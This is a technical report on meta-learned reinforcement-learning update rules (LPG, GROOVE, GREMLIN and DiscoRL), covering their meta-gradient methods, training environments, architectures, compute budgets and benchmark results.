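The size of the effect may be quite different in LPG, though. The bandit ranks learning rates by the return at the end of a lifetime, so it can compensate if meta-training makes π̂ too small. But its range is limited. In the tabular chains, the highest available rate was only four times the lowest. The policy's entropy term also works against rules that stop exploring too soon. Neither the bandit nor the entropy term gives the meta-gradient information about the agent's return hundreds of updates later.

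### Scoring whole lifetimes

Evolution strategies, the kind of search used in Evolved Policy Gradients, avoid the window by not differentiating through the updates at all. Jackson and colleagues used them for temporally aware LPG, the version whose inputs include the agent's progress through its lifetime. For each random noise vector ε, they train one agent with η + σε and another with η − σε, where σ sets the size of the noise. Both agents complete a whole lifetime in the same environment. If F is the final return, the estimate of the gradient is

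E[(ε/2σ)(F(η + σε) − F(η − σε))]

In practice, training used only which agent of each pair did better, so environments with large returns do not dominate the average. Memory use does not grow with the length of an agent's lifetime, because nothing has to be stored for a backward pass.

Rules found in this way sacrifice short-term return, which a five-update window would penalise. At any given step, agents with a long lifetime ahead of them usually had a lower return than agents with a short one, but they finished with a higher return. Adding a hand-designed learning-rate schedule to ordinary LPG made no significant difference, so the gain required more than simply decaying the learning rate.

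The version trained with meta-gradients produced agents with lower returns at every lifetime length, and the size of its updates changed in nearly the same way over short and long lifetimes. This fits the short-horizon explanation, since no single window shows how the best behaviour depends on the time remaining. But the two methods differ in more than their horizon, because evolution strategies also smooth the objective and the pairwise comparison puts all environments on the same scale. Jackson and colleagues write only that the results "potentially suggest" that truncated optimisation is insufficient for discovering long-sighted algorithms.

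With evolution strategies, every change to η requires complete lifetimes. Vicol and colleagues propose persistent evolution strategies, which allow a change after each short window without ignoring long-term effects. Each copy of the agent keeps its parameters from window to window, but the rule's weights get new noise each time. The copy's result in the tenth window depends on the noise in all ten windows, so the method multiplies that result by the sum of all ten noise vectors, whereas ordinary truncated evolution strategies use only the latest one. Vicol and colleagues prove that the resulting gradient estimate is unbiased for a smoothed version of the full objective, but the variance of the summed noise grows with the number of windows. They tested the method on tuning hyperparameters, training a learned optimiser and training a control policy, but not on learning a reinforcement-learning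 update rule.

### Making longer windows cheaper

A more direct response is to backpropagate through more updates, but this takes more computation. Bonnet, Caron and colleagues also found, in *One Step at a Time*, that meta-gradients over several updates give a better signal on average but are so much noisier that performance suffers. They propose mixing gradients over different numbers of updates to trade bias against variance.

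*Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computing resources needed to calculate the meta-gradient. An agent's update already contains a gradient, so the meta-gradient involves second derivatives. To pass a vector back through an update, the software has to multiply it by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the agent's loss. Standard software does this by backpropagating through the agent's own backward pass, which requires storing that pass's intermediate results.

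For smooth losses, H is symmetric, so the product vH contains the same numbers as Hv, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as θ moves in the direction v. Forward-mode differentiation can compute this rate alongside the gradient without storing those intermediate results, and the resulting meta-gradient is still exact.

Kemaev and colleagues tested the method on three meta-learning tasks with language models of 57 to 306 million parameters and windows of two, four or eight updates. It reduced the memory for intermediate results by about 75% in 80% of configurations, and by more than 90% in the best cases. The median reduction in time was 12%, and the largest was 25%.

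These savings make each update in the window less demanding, but the computation still grows in proportion to the number of updates. The memory for the agent's parameters grows the same way, because the system stores a copy for each update. At LPG's batch size, a window over a whole 3-million-step lifetime would need about 470 times as many copies as a window of five updates.

Mixed-mode differentiation is one of the techniques that Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) say made DiscoRL's meta-training feasible, along with recomputing intermediate results, using lower numerical precision and moving parameters out of the accelerator's memory. DiscoRL's agents had longer lifetimes than LPG's, between 20 and 200 million steps according to Gaspard, a second-hand source for this figure. Even with these techniques, computing an exact meta-gradient through such long lifetimes would probably be impractical.

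## From grid worlds to Atari, and how the training environments shape transfer

Oh and colleagues meta-trained LPG's rule on 15 toy environments, in which an agent collects objects on a small grid or walks along a chain of states. They then froze the rule and used it to train new agents on 57 Atari games. Agents learned complex behaviour on many of them, although A2C remained better overall. How well a rule transfers depends heavily on its training environments, and later researchers have looked for systematic ways to choose them.

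### The 15 training environments

The environments form three families, each with five environments. Two of the families are grid worlds, where the agent moves around a board and collects objects worth 1 or −1. Each object has a probability of ending the episode when the agent collects it, and a probability of reappearing at each later step. For every lifetime, the system picks one of two sets of actions at random. One set has nine moves, including staying in place, and the agent collects whatever it walks onto. The other adds nine actions for picking up objects from adjacent positions.

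| Family | Environment | Size | Rewards | Longest episode (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular grid world | Dense | 11 × 11 | two objects worth 1, two worth −1 | 500 |
| | Sparse | 13 × 13 | one of each, and both end the episode | 50 |
| | Long horizon | 11 × 11 | two of each | 1,000 |
| | Longer horizon | 7 × 9 | two worth 1, five worth −1 | 2,000 |
| | Long dense | 11 × 11 | four worth 1 | 2,000 |
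| Random grid world | Dense | 11 × 11 | two of each | 500 |
| | Long horizon | 11 × 11 | two of each | 1,000 |
| | Small | 5 × 7 | two of each | 500 |
| | Small sparse | 5 × 7 | one worth 1, two worth −1, and all end the episode | 50 |
| | Very dense | 11 × 11 | one worth 1 | 2,000 |
| Delayed chain | Short | 5–30 states | 1 or −1 at the end | 30 |
| | Short and noisy | 5–30 states | the same, plus random rewards on the way | 30 |
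| | Long | 5–50 states | 1 or −1 at the end | 50 |
| | Long and noisy | 5–50 states | the same, plus random rewards on the way | 50 |
| | State distraction | 5–30 states | 1 or −1 at the end | 30 |

In a tabular grid world, the objects keep the same locations throughout a lifetime, so an agent can memorize a route. Its table needs a separate entry for each combination of the agent's position and which objects are present. With four objects on an 11 × 11 grid, that makes 121 × 2⁴ = 1,936 states. The sparse version mainly tests exploration, because the agent has 50 steps to find the only good object. The long-horizon version requires planning. A good object takes 100 steps on average to reappear. An agent that touches a bad object loses one point, and half the time the episode ends, so it also loses all its later rewards.

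In the random grid worlds, objects start each episode in new places and reappear at random locations. There are far too many possible boards for a table, so the agent needs a neural network that can generalise to boards it has not seen. In the very dense version, a single object reappears elsewhere as soon as the agent collects it, so the return depends on how directly the agent walks to a visible target. These five environments and the state-distraction chain are the only training environments in which the rule updates a network's shared weights, as it does on Atari.

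The delayed chains test credit assignment, or working out which earlier action caused a reward. Only the first action matters, and the correct choice changes at random between episodes, but the agent can tell from the state which choice is correct. In the noisy versions, rewards along the way can obscure the reward that depends on the first action. If all 48 steps between the first and last of a 50-step chain gave a random reward of 1 or −1, the sum of those rewards would have a standard deviation of about 7, while the agent's choice changes the return by only 2. In the state-distraction chain, 20 of the 22 bits the agent observes are random and irrelevant.

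LPG's agents did better than A2C's on most of these environments in tests with 64 random seeds. A2C also supplied the meta-gradient, so the search found a rule that outperforms the algorithm that guided it on these tasks. Oh and colleagues interpret this as specialisation and suggest that a learned rule may be the better choice for someone interested in one class of problems.

LPG-V, the variant with an ordinary value function, was not clearly better than A2C. Oh and colleagues conclude that the invented prediction is the key to LPG's performance. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper was less convinced, noting that LPG-V would be expected to do worse unless its regularisers, architecture and hyperparameters had been tuned as carefully as LPG's.

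### The Atari test

For Atari, Oh and colleagues gave each agent a network with three convolutional layers and a layer of 512 units, and trained it with the frozen rule. By the end of training, agents exceeded human performance on 14 of the 57 games. The rule performed worse than A2C overall but better on a few games, including Tutankham. Its agents learned slowly on Breakout and converged early to a poor policy on Yars' Revenge.

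The meta-gradient never included any Atari experience, but Atari scores influenced which rule was tested. Oh and colleagues used performance on Breakout and Boxing to choose the best candidate rule and the agents' hyperparameters, searching over three learning rates and three values of α_y. The results on those two games are therefore not held-out tests, and the other 55 games share an emulator and a style of play with them. Learning on Breakout was still slow even though the game was used for selection.

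The Atari agents also used the extra baseline output f(s), which was not part of meta-training. The three runs per game show how much results vary between agents that use the selected rule, but not how much they would vary if repeating meta-training produced a different η.

The count of 14 games is also a coarse measure, because it would not change if a rule doubled its score on 30 games without passing the human score on any of them. Oh and colleagues plot their count beside those of hand-designed algorithms from different years, including DQN and Rainbow, but warn that the comparison is approximate because the algorithms used different networks and preprocessing.

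Atari lifetimes were probably much longer than those in meta-training. The learning curves cover 200 million frames, or 50 million steps if an agent acts once every four frames, as is common on Atari. At 600 steps per update, an agent would make about 83,000 updates, compared with about 23,400 in the longest training lifetimes. In their work on temporally aware rules, Jackson and colleagues warn that a rule can overfit to the length of its training lifetimes as well as to the tasks. On Yars' Revenge, ordinary LPG's fixed schedule for reducing a policy's randomness could have made the agent stop exploring too soon, but the learning curve alone is not enough to confirm this.

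All of these games have discrete actions. Another reviewer of the paper by Oh and colleagues asked for tests on continuous control, such as simulated robots, and left the score unchanged because the revised paper had none. The Atari result therefore shows transfer to much more complex observations and behaviour, but not to other kinds of action.

### The number and kind of environments

Oh and colleagues also meta-trained LPG on smaller sets of environments. LPG exceeded human level on more games as the training set grew, and the delayed chains especially improved transfer. They suggest that a small, carefully designed set of environments might be enough to learn a general rule, and that a larger set might make a general-purpose algorithm feasible.

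The chains may help because they put more pressure on meta-training to make the prediction y useful. In the longer chains, the rule depends on y to connect the first action with the final reward. The grid worlds also have long episodes, but an agent can earn some reward there by learning to pick up whatever is nearby. The chains offer no such partial success. Oh and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

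Their curve shows that the training environments matter, but not why. It rests on only three environment sets, as Jackson and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper, and these sets differ in both the number and type of tasks. The improvement attributed to the chains might partly come from having more environments of any kind. Three points are also too few to show whether the gains would continue beyond 15 environments or level off.

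Jackson and colleagues separated the two factors by meta-training LPG on random samples of 1 to 1,024 grid-world levels. A level is one configuration of walls, starting position, objects and episode length. Because every sample came from the same distribution, only the number of levels differed systematically. They then tested the rules on four games from Min-Atar, a set of simplified Atari games. The correlation between the number of levels and average performance was 0.86. Their supplementary material lists correlations of 0.80 for Breakout, 0.78 for Space Invaders, 0.64 for Freeway and 0.30 for Asterix, where the result was not statistically significant.

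To test how the kind of training level affects transfer, Jackson and colleagues trained rules on the five hand-designed tabular grid worlds from the original LPG set, with one board slightly enlarged. These rules transferred better than rules trained on 64 random levels, and on Asterix they beat rules trained on 1,024. The hand-designed levels emphasise randomness and credit assignment, while randomly sampled levels are rarely demanding. For example, randomly placed walls seldom form a maze with a long path to an object.

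This experiment supports both parts of the original claim, but only for grid worlds. It did not include the delayed chains, so their contribution remains uncertain. Even with the best sets of levels, average scores stayed below about 0.6 on a scale where A2C scores 1.

The DiscoRL results are hard to interpret for the same reason. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) report that performance rose with the number, diversity and complexity of training environments, but the change from Disco57 to Disco103 both increased the number of environments and added two new families of them.

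### Choosing levels by algorithmic regret

Jackson and colleagues propose GROOVE (General RL Optimizers Obtained Via Environment Design), which automatically finds levels where the current update rule does badly but could do better, and concentrates meta-training on them. This would be useful if a few well-chosen levels are worth many random ones.

Simply choosing levels with a low return would not work, because the search would favour impossible levels. Regret avoids this by comparing the result with what was achievable. For a level φ, let V_φ(η) be the expected return at the end of a lifetime of an agent that learns with rule η. The regret of the rule is

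Regret(η, φ) = V_φ(η*_φ) − V_φ(η)

where η*_φ denotes the best rule parameters for that level. Finding η*_φ is generally intractable, so GROOVE replaces the best rule with a hand-designed algorithm 𝒜, normally A2C. This gives the algorithmic regret:

AR(η, φ) = V_φ(𝒜) − V_φ(η)

If an A2C agent finishes with a return of 0.9 on a level and an agent trained with the learned rule finishes with 0.6, the algorithmic regret is 0.3, so the level is a good candidate for further training. The regret is 0 if both agents get 0 because walls block the only object, or if both solve the level equally well. It is negative if the learned rule does better than A2C.

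GROOVE runs 512 lifetimes in parallel and computes its meta-gradients as LPG does. Each lifetime lasts 2,500 updates. At the end, GROOVE calculates regret by comparing the final performance of the learned rule's agent with that of an A2C agent trained alongside it. It uses this score to update a buffer of up to 4,000 high-regret levels. The next lifetime replays a level from the buffer with probability 0.5 and otherwise uses a new random one. As η improves, the regret on a given level can fall, so the buffer can shift towards levels that are still difficult.

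Measuring regret once takes a lot of compute because it requires two complete lifetimes. This is one reason GROOVE selects from random levels instead of training a second network to design them. The grid worlds run on a GPU, which kept meta-training to about three hours on a single V100.

Before using regret throughout meta-training, Jackson and colleagues tested whether it identifies useful levels. They trained an LPG rule to convergence, ranked 10,000 unseen levels by that rule's final regret, and meta-trained new rules on the highest-ranked ones. These rules did better on Min-Atar than rules trained on the same number of random levels. The advantage shrank as the sets grew, probably because larger sets had to include levels with lower regret. With more than 64 levels, each method did better on two of the four games.

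Jackson and colleagues mainly compared GROOVE with an LPG rule they had retrained on random grid worlds, not with the original rule trained on 15 environments. On unseen grid worlds, agents trained with LPG fell short of 75% of A2C's return on nearly three times as many tasks as agents trained with GROOVE. The two methods performed about equally on the easier half of tasks, so GROOVE's gain in reliability came from the harder ones.

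On Atari, GROOVE had the higher mean score on 39 games and LPG on 17, and they tied on Montezuma's Revenge. The experiment used five meta-training runs of each method, so it covers variation between rules, which three runs with one selected rule could not. The differences on individual games are mostly uncertain. The supplementary material marks only 12 of the 57 differences as significant, and about three would reach that threshold by chance if the methods were equally good. The evidence for an improvement across the whole benchmark is stronger, because Jackson and colleagues also found significant gains in two aggregate measures.

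Both methods still performed poorly by ordinary standards. The interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, was only around a tenth of human performance for either method. Better training levels helped, but did not bring the rule close to the best hand-designed algorithms.

A smaller test used Procgen, a benchmark whose games generate new levels automatically. GROOVE outperformed LPG on two of four games, LPG outperformed GROOVE on one, and they performed equally well on the fourth. Jackson and colleagues chose these games because A2C could learn them, while it could not learn most of the others in the benchmark.

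The choice of reference 𝒜 affects which levels count as useful. On Min-Atar, rules trained with A2C as the reference transferred better than those trained with PPO, a random agent or an expert. Selecting levels by regret relative to the optimal policy also worked less well than using algorithmic regret on all four games, even though optimal-policy regret is computed from the exact best possible return. Jackson and colleagues suggest that optimal-policy regret selects artificially difficult levels. For example, a maze might have an optimal return of 1 even though no algorithm is likely to find the exit within a lifetime. Its optimal-policy regret would stay at 1, but its algorithmic regret would be 0 because A2C fails too.

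A2C is therefore a useful but limited baseline for choosing levels. If neither A2C nor the current learned rule can solve a level, algorithmic regret does not prioritize it, even if a better rule could solve it. GROOVE can then select that level only through random sampling. As the learned rule overtakes A2C on more levels, the score also gives less information about where the rule could improve.

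### Learning from random neural games

GROOVE selects its training environments automatically, but from a family of grid worlds designed by humans. Gaspard's GREMLIN, the small DiscoRL-style experiment whose training scores appear above, instead used neural networks with random weights as environments. This method could generate a practically unlimited number of games, although the experiment trained on only 16.

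Each game has a state of 32 numbers between −1 and 1, four actions and episodes of exactly 128 steps. A random network computes a proposed next state from the current state, the action and, in a quarter of games on average, some noise. The state then moves part of the way towards that proposal. Two more random networks determine the reward:

r = −½ · 1{a ≠ a*(s)} + ½ f(s′)

The network a*, called the strategy anchor, picks one preferred action in each state. The indicator 1{…} equals 1 if the agent chooses a different action and 0 otherwise. The network f gives the next state s′ a score between −1 and 1. If f(s′) is 0.4, for example, the agent gets a reward of 0.2 for the preferred action and −0.3 for any other action that leads to a state with the same score. Always following the anchor may not be optimal, because a different action may lead to states with higher scores later.

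Random networks do not necessarily make useful games, so Gaspard screened them. He trained two Double DQN agents on each candidate and kept the game only if both reliably beat the best constant action and the best repeating sequence of actions. From the first 48 games that passed, he chose the eight where Double DQN had the largest advantage over these simple policies, four where it also beat the anchor, and four at random from the rest. Unlike GROOVE, this procedure did not change the selection of games as the rule improved.

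The discovery run trained 32 agents in parallel and took about 616 GPU-hours. The evaluation used 26 games: the 16 training games, four held-out neural games that had passed the screen, and six games designed by people. New agents that learned with the frozen rule got higher mean returns on all 26 than agents with the untrained rule. DQN did better than GREMLIN on every game except one of the held-out neural games.

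On those four games, GREMLIN closed 96% of the gap between random actions and DQN, about as much as on the training games. It transferred less well to the human-designed games. The last column below gives the share of the gap between the untrained rule and DQN that GREMLIN closed, calculated from Gaspard's mean returns. The four Atari agents received the console's memory instead of screen images.

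| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | DQN | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −498.7 | −227.1 | −82.5 | 65% |
| LunarLander | −184.6 | 47.4 | 188.2 | 62% |
| Q*bert | 160.8 | 281.9 | 409.0 | 49% |
| Seaquest | 74.9 | 189.5 | 388.5 | 37% |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 9.2 | 27% |
| Space Invaders | 150.0 | 178.1 | 297.1 | 19% |

Individual agents' scores varied widely around these averages. On Space Invaders, three of the five GREMLIN agents scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN's average, while the other two scored 19 and 34. The improvement was more consistent on LunarLander and Seaquest, where all five agents outscored every agent that used the untrained rule.

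The training games may explain part of the weaker transfer. They give a reward at every step and last only 128 steps. In Acrobot, by contrast, the agent has to swing a jointed pendulum up to a target height, and gets a penalty at every step until it succeeds. After 500,000 steps, GREMLIN's agents had almost never reached the target. By 4 million steps, four of the five had learned to reach it. Agents can therefore learn from delayed rewards with this rule, but they took far longer than DQN's agents, which were close to their final score by 500,000 steps.

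GREMLIN's small meta-training budget is another possible explanation for the gap to DQN. Gaspard puts Disco57's meta-training at about 34.2 billion steps, roughly 150 times as many as GREMLIN's. The agents differ too much for a direct comparison, but a longer run might narrow the gap. The screening may also have favoured DQN on the neural games, since it kept only games that a close relative of DQN could learn.

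GREMLIN shows that training on random neural games can turn an untrained rule into one that works on some human-designed tasks. It includes only one discovery run, so it cannot show how reliably this happens. It also does not show that neural games are better for training than grid worlds or other tasks that take little compute, because Gaspard did not train a comparison rule on such tasks with the same budget. He proposes that experiment and a test of whether a constant supply of new games works better than repeated training on the same 16.

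## How DiscoRL enlarged the rule, and what it scored

The original DiscoRL project had a far larger budget than GREMLIN. DiscoRL's rule has more inputs and outputs than LPG's, its agents make more predictions, and meta-training used complete video games instead of toy tasks. The project produced two rules, Disco57, which was meta-trained on 57 Atari games, and Disco103, which was meta-trained on the same games and 46 other environments.

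Google DeepMind's public code, *DiscoRL* (2025), includes the weights of Disco103. An independent developer, asystemoffields, ported it to PyTorch in *disco-torch* and listed the size of each part. The benchmark scores and compute figures below are second-hand, mostly from *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, an online summary of the *Nature* article on DiscoRL.

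### Five outputs instead of two

An LPG agent outputs a policy and a 30-number prediction, while a DiscoRL agent has five outputs. The table gives their sizes for an agent with three actions.

| Output | What it describes | Numbers | What sets its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| π(s) | probability of each action | 3 | human design |
| y(s) | the state | 600 | the learned rule |
| z(s, a) | each action in the state | 1,800 | the learned rule |
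| q(s, a) | expected return after each action | 1,803 | human design |
| p(s, a) | the agent's next policy after each action | 9 | human design |

The prediction y is a larger version of LPG's, and z is new. The difference between them is like that between a state's value and an action's value. In the corridor from the start of the report, cell 2 has a value of 0.524 for the coin-flipping agent. A step right from there has an action value of 0.662, and a step left has 0.386. The agent can use these action values to compare both actions in advance, whereas with only the state's value it has to try an action to find out how it compares with the average. The output z lets meta-training discover predictions specific to each action, although they don't have to resemble returns.

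The other two predictions have fixed meanings. The action-value head q estimates returns. The auxiliary policy prediction p estimates how the agent will behave one step later, so with three actions it contains three distributions, each over the three actions.

These additions change what the search has to discover. LPG's rule had no value function among its inputs, so y had to carry all the information about distant rewards. DiscoRL's rule reads the agent's outputs, including q, as *Paper Notes* describes, so it has a conventional estimate of return while y and z are still arbitrary. This probably makes early meta-training easier, since the search no longer has to discover a useful prediction before it can find a useful policy update. It also means that DiscoRL relied partly on human concepts, since people supplied the value function and the search determined how to use it and what to add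 to it.

### The value head

The head q outputs 601 scores for each action. A softmax turns them into probabilities for 601 fixed points, which are the whole numbers from −300 to 300. Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, sets out how the code converts between these points and returns. A return x first goes through a function that compresses large numbers:

h(x) = sgn(x)(√(|x| + 1) − 1) + 0.001x

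A return of 1 becomes 0.415, a return of 100 becomes 9.15, and a return of 1,000 becomes 31.6. The highest point, 300, corresponds to a return of about 58,700, so the same head can handle games with very different score ranges.

As in C51, the target divides its probability between the two points nearest the compressed return. For a return of 1, it puts 0.585 on the point 0 and 0.415 on the point 1. To read a value from the head, the code averages the points, weighted by their probabilities, and then reverses h. An average of 0.415 converts back to a return of 1. The head can therefore represent values between the 601 points.

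The loss for this head is

L_q = −c Σ w_j log p_j

where w_j is the target probability of point j, p_j is the predicted probability and c is a fixed weight. Its derivative with respect to the score of point j is c(p_j − w_j). Gradient descent therefore raises the scores of points that have too little probability and lowers the others.

The compression makes the estimate differ from the expected return when outcomes vary. Suppose the target for an action is 0 half of the time and 100 the other half. The head converges to an average of 4.57 on the compressed scale, which corresponds to a return of about 30 instead of 50.

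The targets come from Retrace, a hand-designed method for learning from old experience. DiscoRL agents keep recent trajectories in a replay buffer and learn from each one many times, so the current policy may differ from the policy that collected the data. Retrace works backwards through a trajectory with

q̂_t = r_t + γ[v_{t+1} + c_{t+1}(q̂_{t+1} − q_{t+1})]

Here v is the average of q over the current policy's actions. The coefficient c_{t+1} is at most 1 and falls when the current policy is less likely than the old one to take the next action in the trajectory.

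Suppose the agent in the corridor walked right from cell 2 and then right again to the exit, and all its estimates are still 0. The target for the second step is 1. If c is 1, the target for the first step is 0.9. If the current policy is half as likely to take the second step as the old policy was, c falls to 0.5 and the target is 0.45. The old trajectory has less effect on the target because the current agent would often do something else in cell 3.

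### A network with memory across updates

The main network of Disco103, like LPG's, is an LSTM with 256 units that runs backwards through a short stretch of experience. Two small networks compress y and z from 600 numbers each to one number each, as LPG's φ did with its 30 numbers. The LSTM receives 27 numbers at each time step, compared with six in LPG.

Another small network reduces nine numbers about each action to two. It uses the same weights for every action, so the rule works with any number of actions. The part that produces the policy target uses these two numbers and the LSTM's output to score each action.

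LPG had no memory between updates. Disco103 adds a second LSTM, with 128 units, whose state persists across updates throughout an agent's lifetime. According to asystemoffields, this lifetime network takes in 29 averages over the whole batch at each update and compresses them to 16 numbers. The rule then uses the network's state to compute 256 multipliers, one for each unit of the trajectory LSTM. A multiplier near 0 switches a unit off, and a larger one makes the unit count for more.

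The frozen rule can therefore update an agent differently as learning progresses, even though η never changes. For example, it could make smaller updates when rewards rise steadily. Jackson and colleagues had a similar aim with the temporally aware version of LPG, but they gave it the elapsed fraction of the lifetime directly. Disco103's lifetime network works from batch averages, so it has to infer an agent's progress from changes in them.

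Disco103 has about 754,000 weights in total, compared with about 280,000 for LPG, estimated from its layer sizes. Much of the growth comes from the larger predictions, since the two layers that produce the targets for y and z account for about 308,000 of Disco103's weights.

The rule also maintains moving averages of advantages and value errors, which Luo identifies as another way for information about reward size to enter the update. A target network, a copy of the agent whose weights change slowly, adds further stability. Each update sets its weights to 90% of their old values plus 10% of the current agent's.

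### One update, from experience to new weights

In simplified form, the agent's loss is

L(θ) = E[D(π̂, π_θ) + D(ŷ, y_θ) + D(ẑ, z_θ) + L_aux]

D measures distance based on the KL divergence. The rule outputs π̂, ŷ and ẑ, and the code treats them as constants when it computes the gradient. L_aux contains the losses for q and p, whose targets come from hand-written formulas.

The public code includes one environment, Catch, in which a ball falls down a small grid and the agent moves a paddle left or right or keeps it still. Two copies of the game run in parallel. In the setup that Luo describes, each copy contributes 29 steps at a time, which gives 28 transitions. These trajectories go into a buffer that holds 1,024, and the agent learns from a batch of 64. Since two trajectories enter the buffer for every 64 the agent uses, it uses each one about 32 times.

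The rule then processes every trajectory in the batch from the last step to the first. For one of these steps, suppose the agent kept the paddle still and its current policy is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) for left, still and right. From the rewards, the later predictions and the state of the lifetime network, the rule computes a target policy of π̂ = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The divergence between the two is

KL(π̂ ‖ π) = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.3) ≈ 0.193

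The derivative of this loss with respect to the policy's logits is π − π̂, which is (0.1, 0.2, −0.3). One step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 changes the policy to about (0.18, 0.41, 0.41). The agent is now less likely to move left or stay still, and more likely to move right.

LPG could not make this change from this step, because its single number for the chosen action always moves the logits of left and right in the same direction. It could make the change only after the agent tried those actions.

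At the same step, the rule gives y a target of 600 numbers and gives z a target for the action the agent took. Backpropagation combines the gradients from all five outputs and every step in the batch. Adam rescales the results, and the code clips them to between −1 and 1 before multiplying them by the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, no weight can therefore change by more than 0.01 in one update. The lifetime network's new state carries over to the next update.

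DiscoRL's policy target can reproduce LPG's policy updates, within limits. In the earlier LPG example, the chosen action had a probability of 0.6, and the rule's output of 0.5 raised its logit by 0.2 times the learning rate. A target probability of 0.8 for that action has the same effect, because 0.8 − 0.6 is 0.2. But LPG's output has no upper limit, which is one reason its meta-training needed a penalty on large values. A target probability cannot exceed 1, so DiscoRL's policy term can never change a logit by more than the term's weight in the loss.

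### What targets can express that a learned loss cannot

Evolved Policy Gradients, ML³ and MetaGenRL updated the agent with the gradient of a single learned scalar loss. According to *Paper Notes*, the DiscoRL paper argues that a rule that outputs targets is strictly more expressive than such a loss.

Targets can always imitate a scalar loss, at least for small updates. If the gradient of a loss would raise some output by 0.1, a rule can set the target so that the output rises by 0.1. But some updates that use targets, such as bootstrapping, do not follow the gradient of any scalar loss.

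Take the agent's value estimates v₂ and v₃ for cells 2 and 3 of the corridor. When the agent walks right, bootstrapping changes them in proportion to

Δv₂ = 0.9v₃ − v₂ and Δv₃ = 1 − v₃

The estimate for cell 3, v₃, affects the update of cell 2, but the estimate for cell 2, v₂, has no effect on the update of cell 3. Bootstrapping is meant to work this way, since information about the exit should move backwards. But if the update were the gradient of a smooth scalar function, the two effects would have to be equal. Here v₃ affects the change in v₂ at a rate of 0.9, while v₂ affects the change in v₃ at a rate of 0, so no such function exists.

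Using a scalar loss here would bring the estimates for neighboring cells into agreement partly by making a correct estimate worse. Suppose the loss for the first step is ½(0.9v₃ − v₂)², with v₂ = 0 and v₃ = 1, and the estimate for cell 3 is already correct. A gradient descent step raises v₂ by 0.9 times the learning rate, as intended, but it also lowers v₃ by 0.81 times the learning rate.

Programmers normally avoid this by telling the software to treat 0.9v₃ as a constant. Ordinary bootstrapping can then be written as a loss, but a person must choose which quantities are predictions and which are targets. A rule that outputs targets doesn't need a person to make that choice. It can also use one kind of prediction to build the target for another, for example by setting ŷ from later values of z.

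LPG already had this freedom for its prediction y. DiscoRL extends it to the policy and to z. The larger space contains more useful rules but also more useless ones, so expressiveness does not explain why the search succeeded. Its success depended on the training environments and a great deal of computation.

### The two discovery runs

DiscoRL's meta-training used the same basic method as LPG's. The table compares the scale of the runs. Multiplying cores by hours gives core-hours, though LPG's run used older chips.

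| | LPG | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 15 toy tasks | 57 Atari games | Atari, 16 ProcGen games, 30 DMLab tasks |
| Parallel agents | 960 | 128 | 206 |
| Hardware | 16 TPUv2 cores | 1,024 TPUv3 cores | 2,048 TPUv3 cores |
| Duration | about 24 hours | 64 hours | 60 hours |
| Core-hours | about 384 | about 65,500 | about 122,900 |

According to *Paper Notes*, the best rule for Atari appeared after about 600 million steps per game. Over 57 games, that is 34.2 billion steps, about 3.4 times as many as in LPG's run, but the core-hours increased by a factor of about 170. Most of the increase therefore came from using more compute per step. The agents processed images with large networks, and the system had to differentiate through those networks' updates. Mixed-mode differentiation helped keep the compute manageable.

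*Paper Notes* compares 600 million steps to about three full experiments on each game and calls this surprisingly efficient. Designing a rule by hand can take many more experiments, but the comparison is based only on the agents' experience. A step of discovery takes more computation than a step of ordinary training because of the meta-gradient, and few laboratories could run 1,024 cores for nearly three days.

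Some games produce much larger meta-gradients than others, so running many together requires balancing them. LPG averaged the meta-gradients and then applied Adam. Gaspard, who followed DiscoRL's procedure on a smaller scale, limited the size of each agent's meta-gradient and passed it through Adam separately before averaging. Adam largely removes differences in overall size, so no single game could dominate. He also collected separate experience to score the agents, which took 43 million of his 224.8 million steps.

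Long runs on thousands of cores also have to survive hardware failures. Oh and colleagues made the agents, environments and meta-learning deterministic and able to resume from saved checkpoints, so they could reproduce a run exactly.

### Scores on games used for discovery

After discovery, the experimenters froze Disco57 and used it to train new agents on the same 57 Atari games. These agents reached an interquartile mean score of 13.86, which *Paper Notes* describes as higher than the score of any previously published hand-designed rule.

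Suppose eight games have scores of 0.2, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 300. The ordinary mean is 48.5, almost entirely because of the last game. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, here 2, 5, 10 and 20, which gives 9.25. With 57 scores, a quarter is 14.25, so the calculation leaves out 14 games at each end and gives the next game at each end three-quarters of its normal weight.

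This calculation usually uses Atari scores scaled so that random play is 0 and a human tester's score is 1. On that scale, 13.86 means that in the middle half of results, agents averaged nearly 14 times the human tester's margin over random play. One extraordinary score inflates this measure much less than it would a mean. But the measure also hides failures, because it would be the same if the agents had learned nothing on the 14 hardest games.

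This result shows that the search worked, but not that the rule transfers. The test agents were new, but meta-training had tuned the rule for billions of steps to help agents learn these same games. The rule receives no screen images, so it could not store a strategy for Breakout. Like LPG's rule, it could still specialise in features that its training games share, including how quickly a network of a certain size learns.

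LPG's meta-training included no Atari games, so the gap between 13.86 and LPG's figure of around 0.1 does not show better transfer.

Disco103 performed about as well as Disco57 on Atari, even though its training also covered ProcGen and DMLab-30.

### Scores on games new to the rule

Oh and colleagues call some of their tests zero-shot, meaning that the rule received no further training before the test, although each new agent still had to learn.

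ProcGen and DMLab-30 were new to Disco57 but were training environments for Disco103. DMLab-30 is a set of first-person tasks in three-dimensional worlds. Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban were new to both rules. Crafter is a survival game in which the agent gathers resources and makes tools, NetHack is a long and complicated dungeon game, and Sokoban is a set of box-pushing puzzles. The results in the table come from *Paper Notes*.

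| Benchmark | New to Disco57 | New to Disco103 | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | no | no | 13.86 | similar |
| ProcGen | yes | no | beat the published methods in the comparison | better than Disco57 |
| DMLab-30 | yes | no | no score given | no score given |
| Crafter | yes | yes | competitive | human level |
| NetHack | yes | yes | third on a 2021 leaderboard | better than Disco57 |
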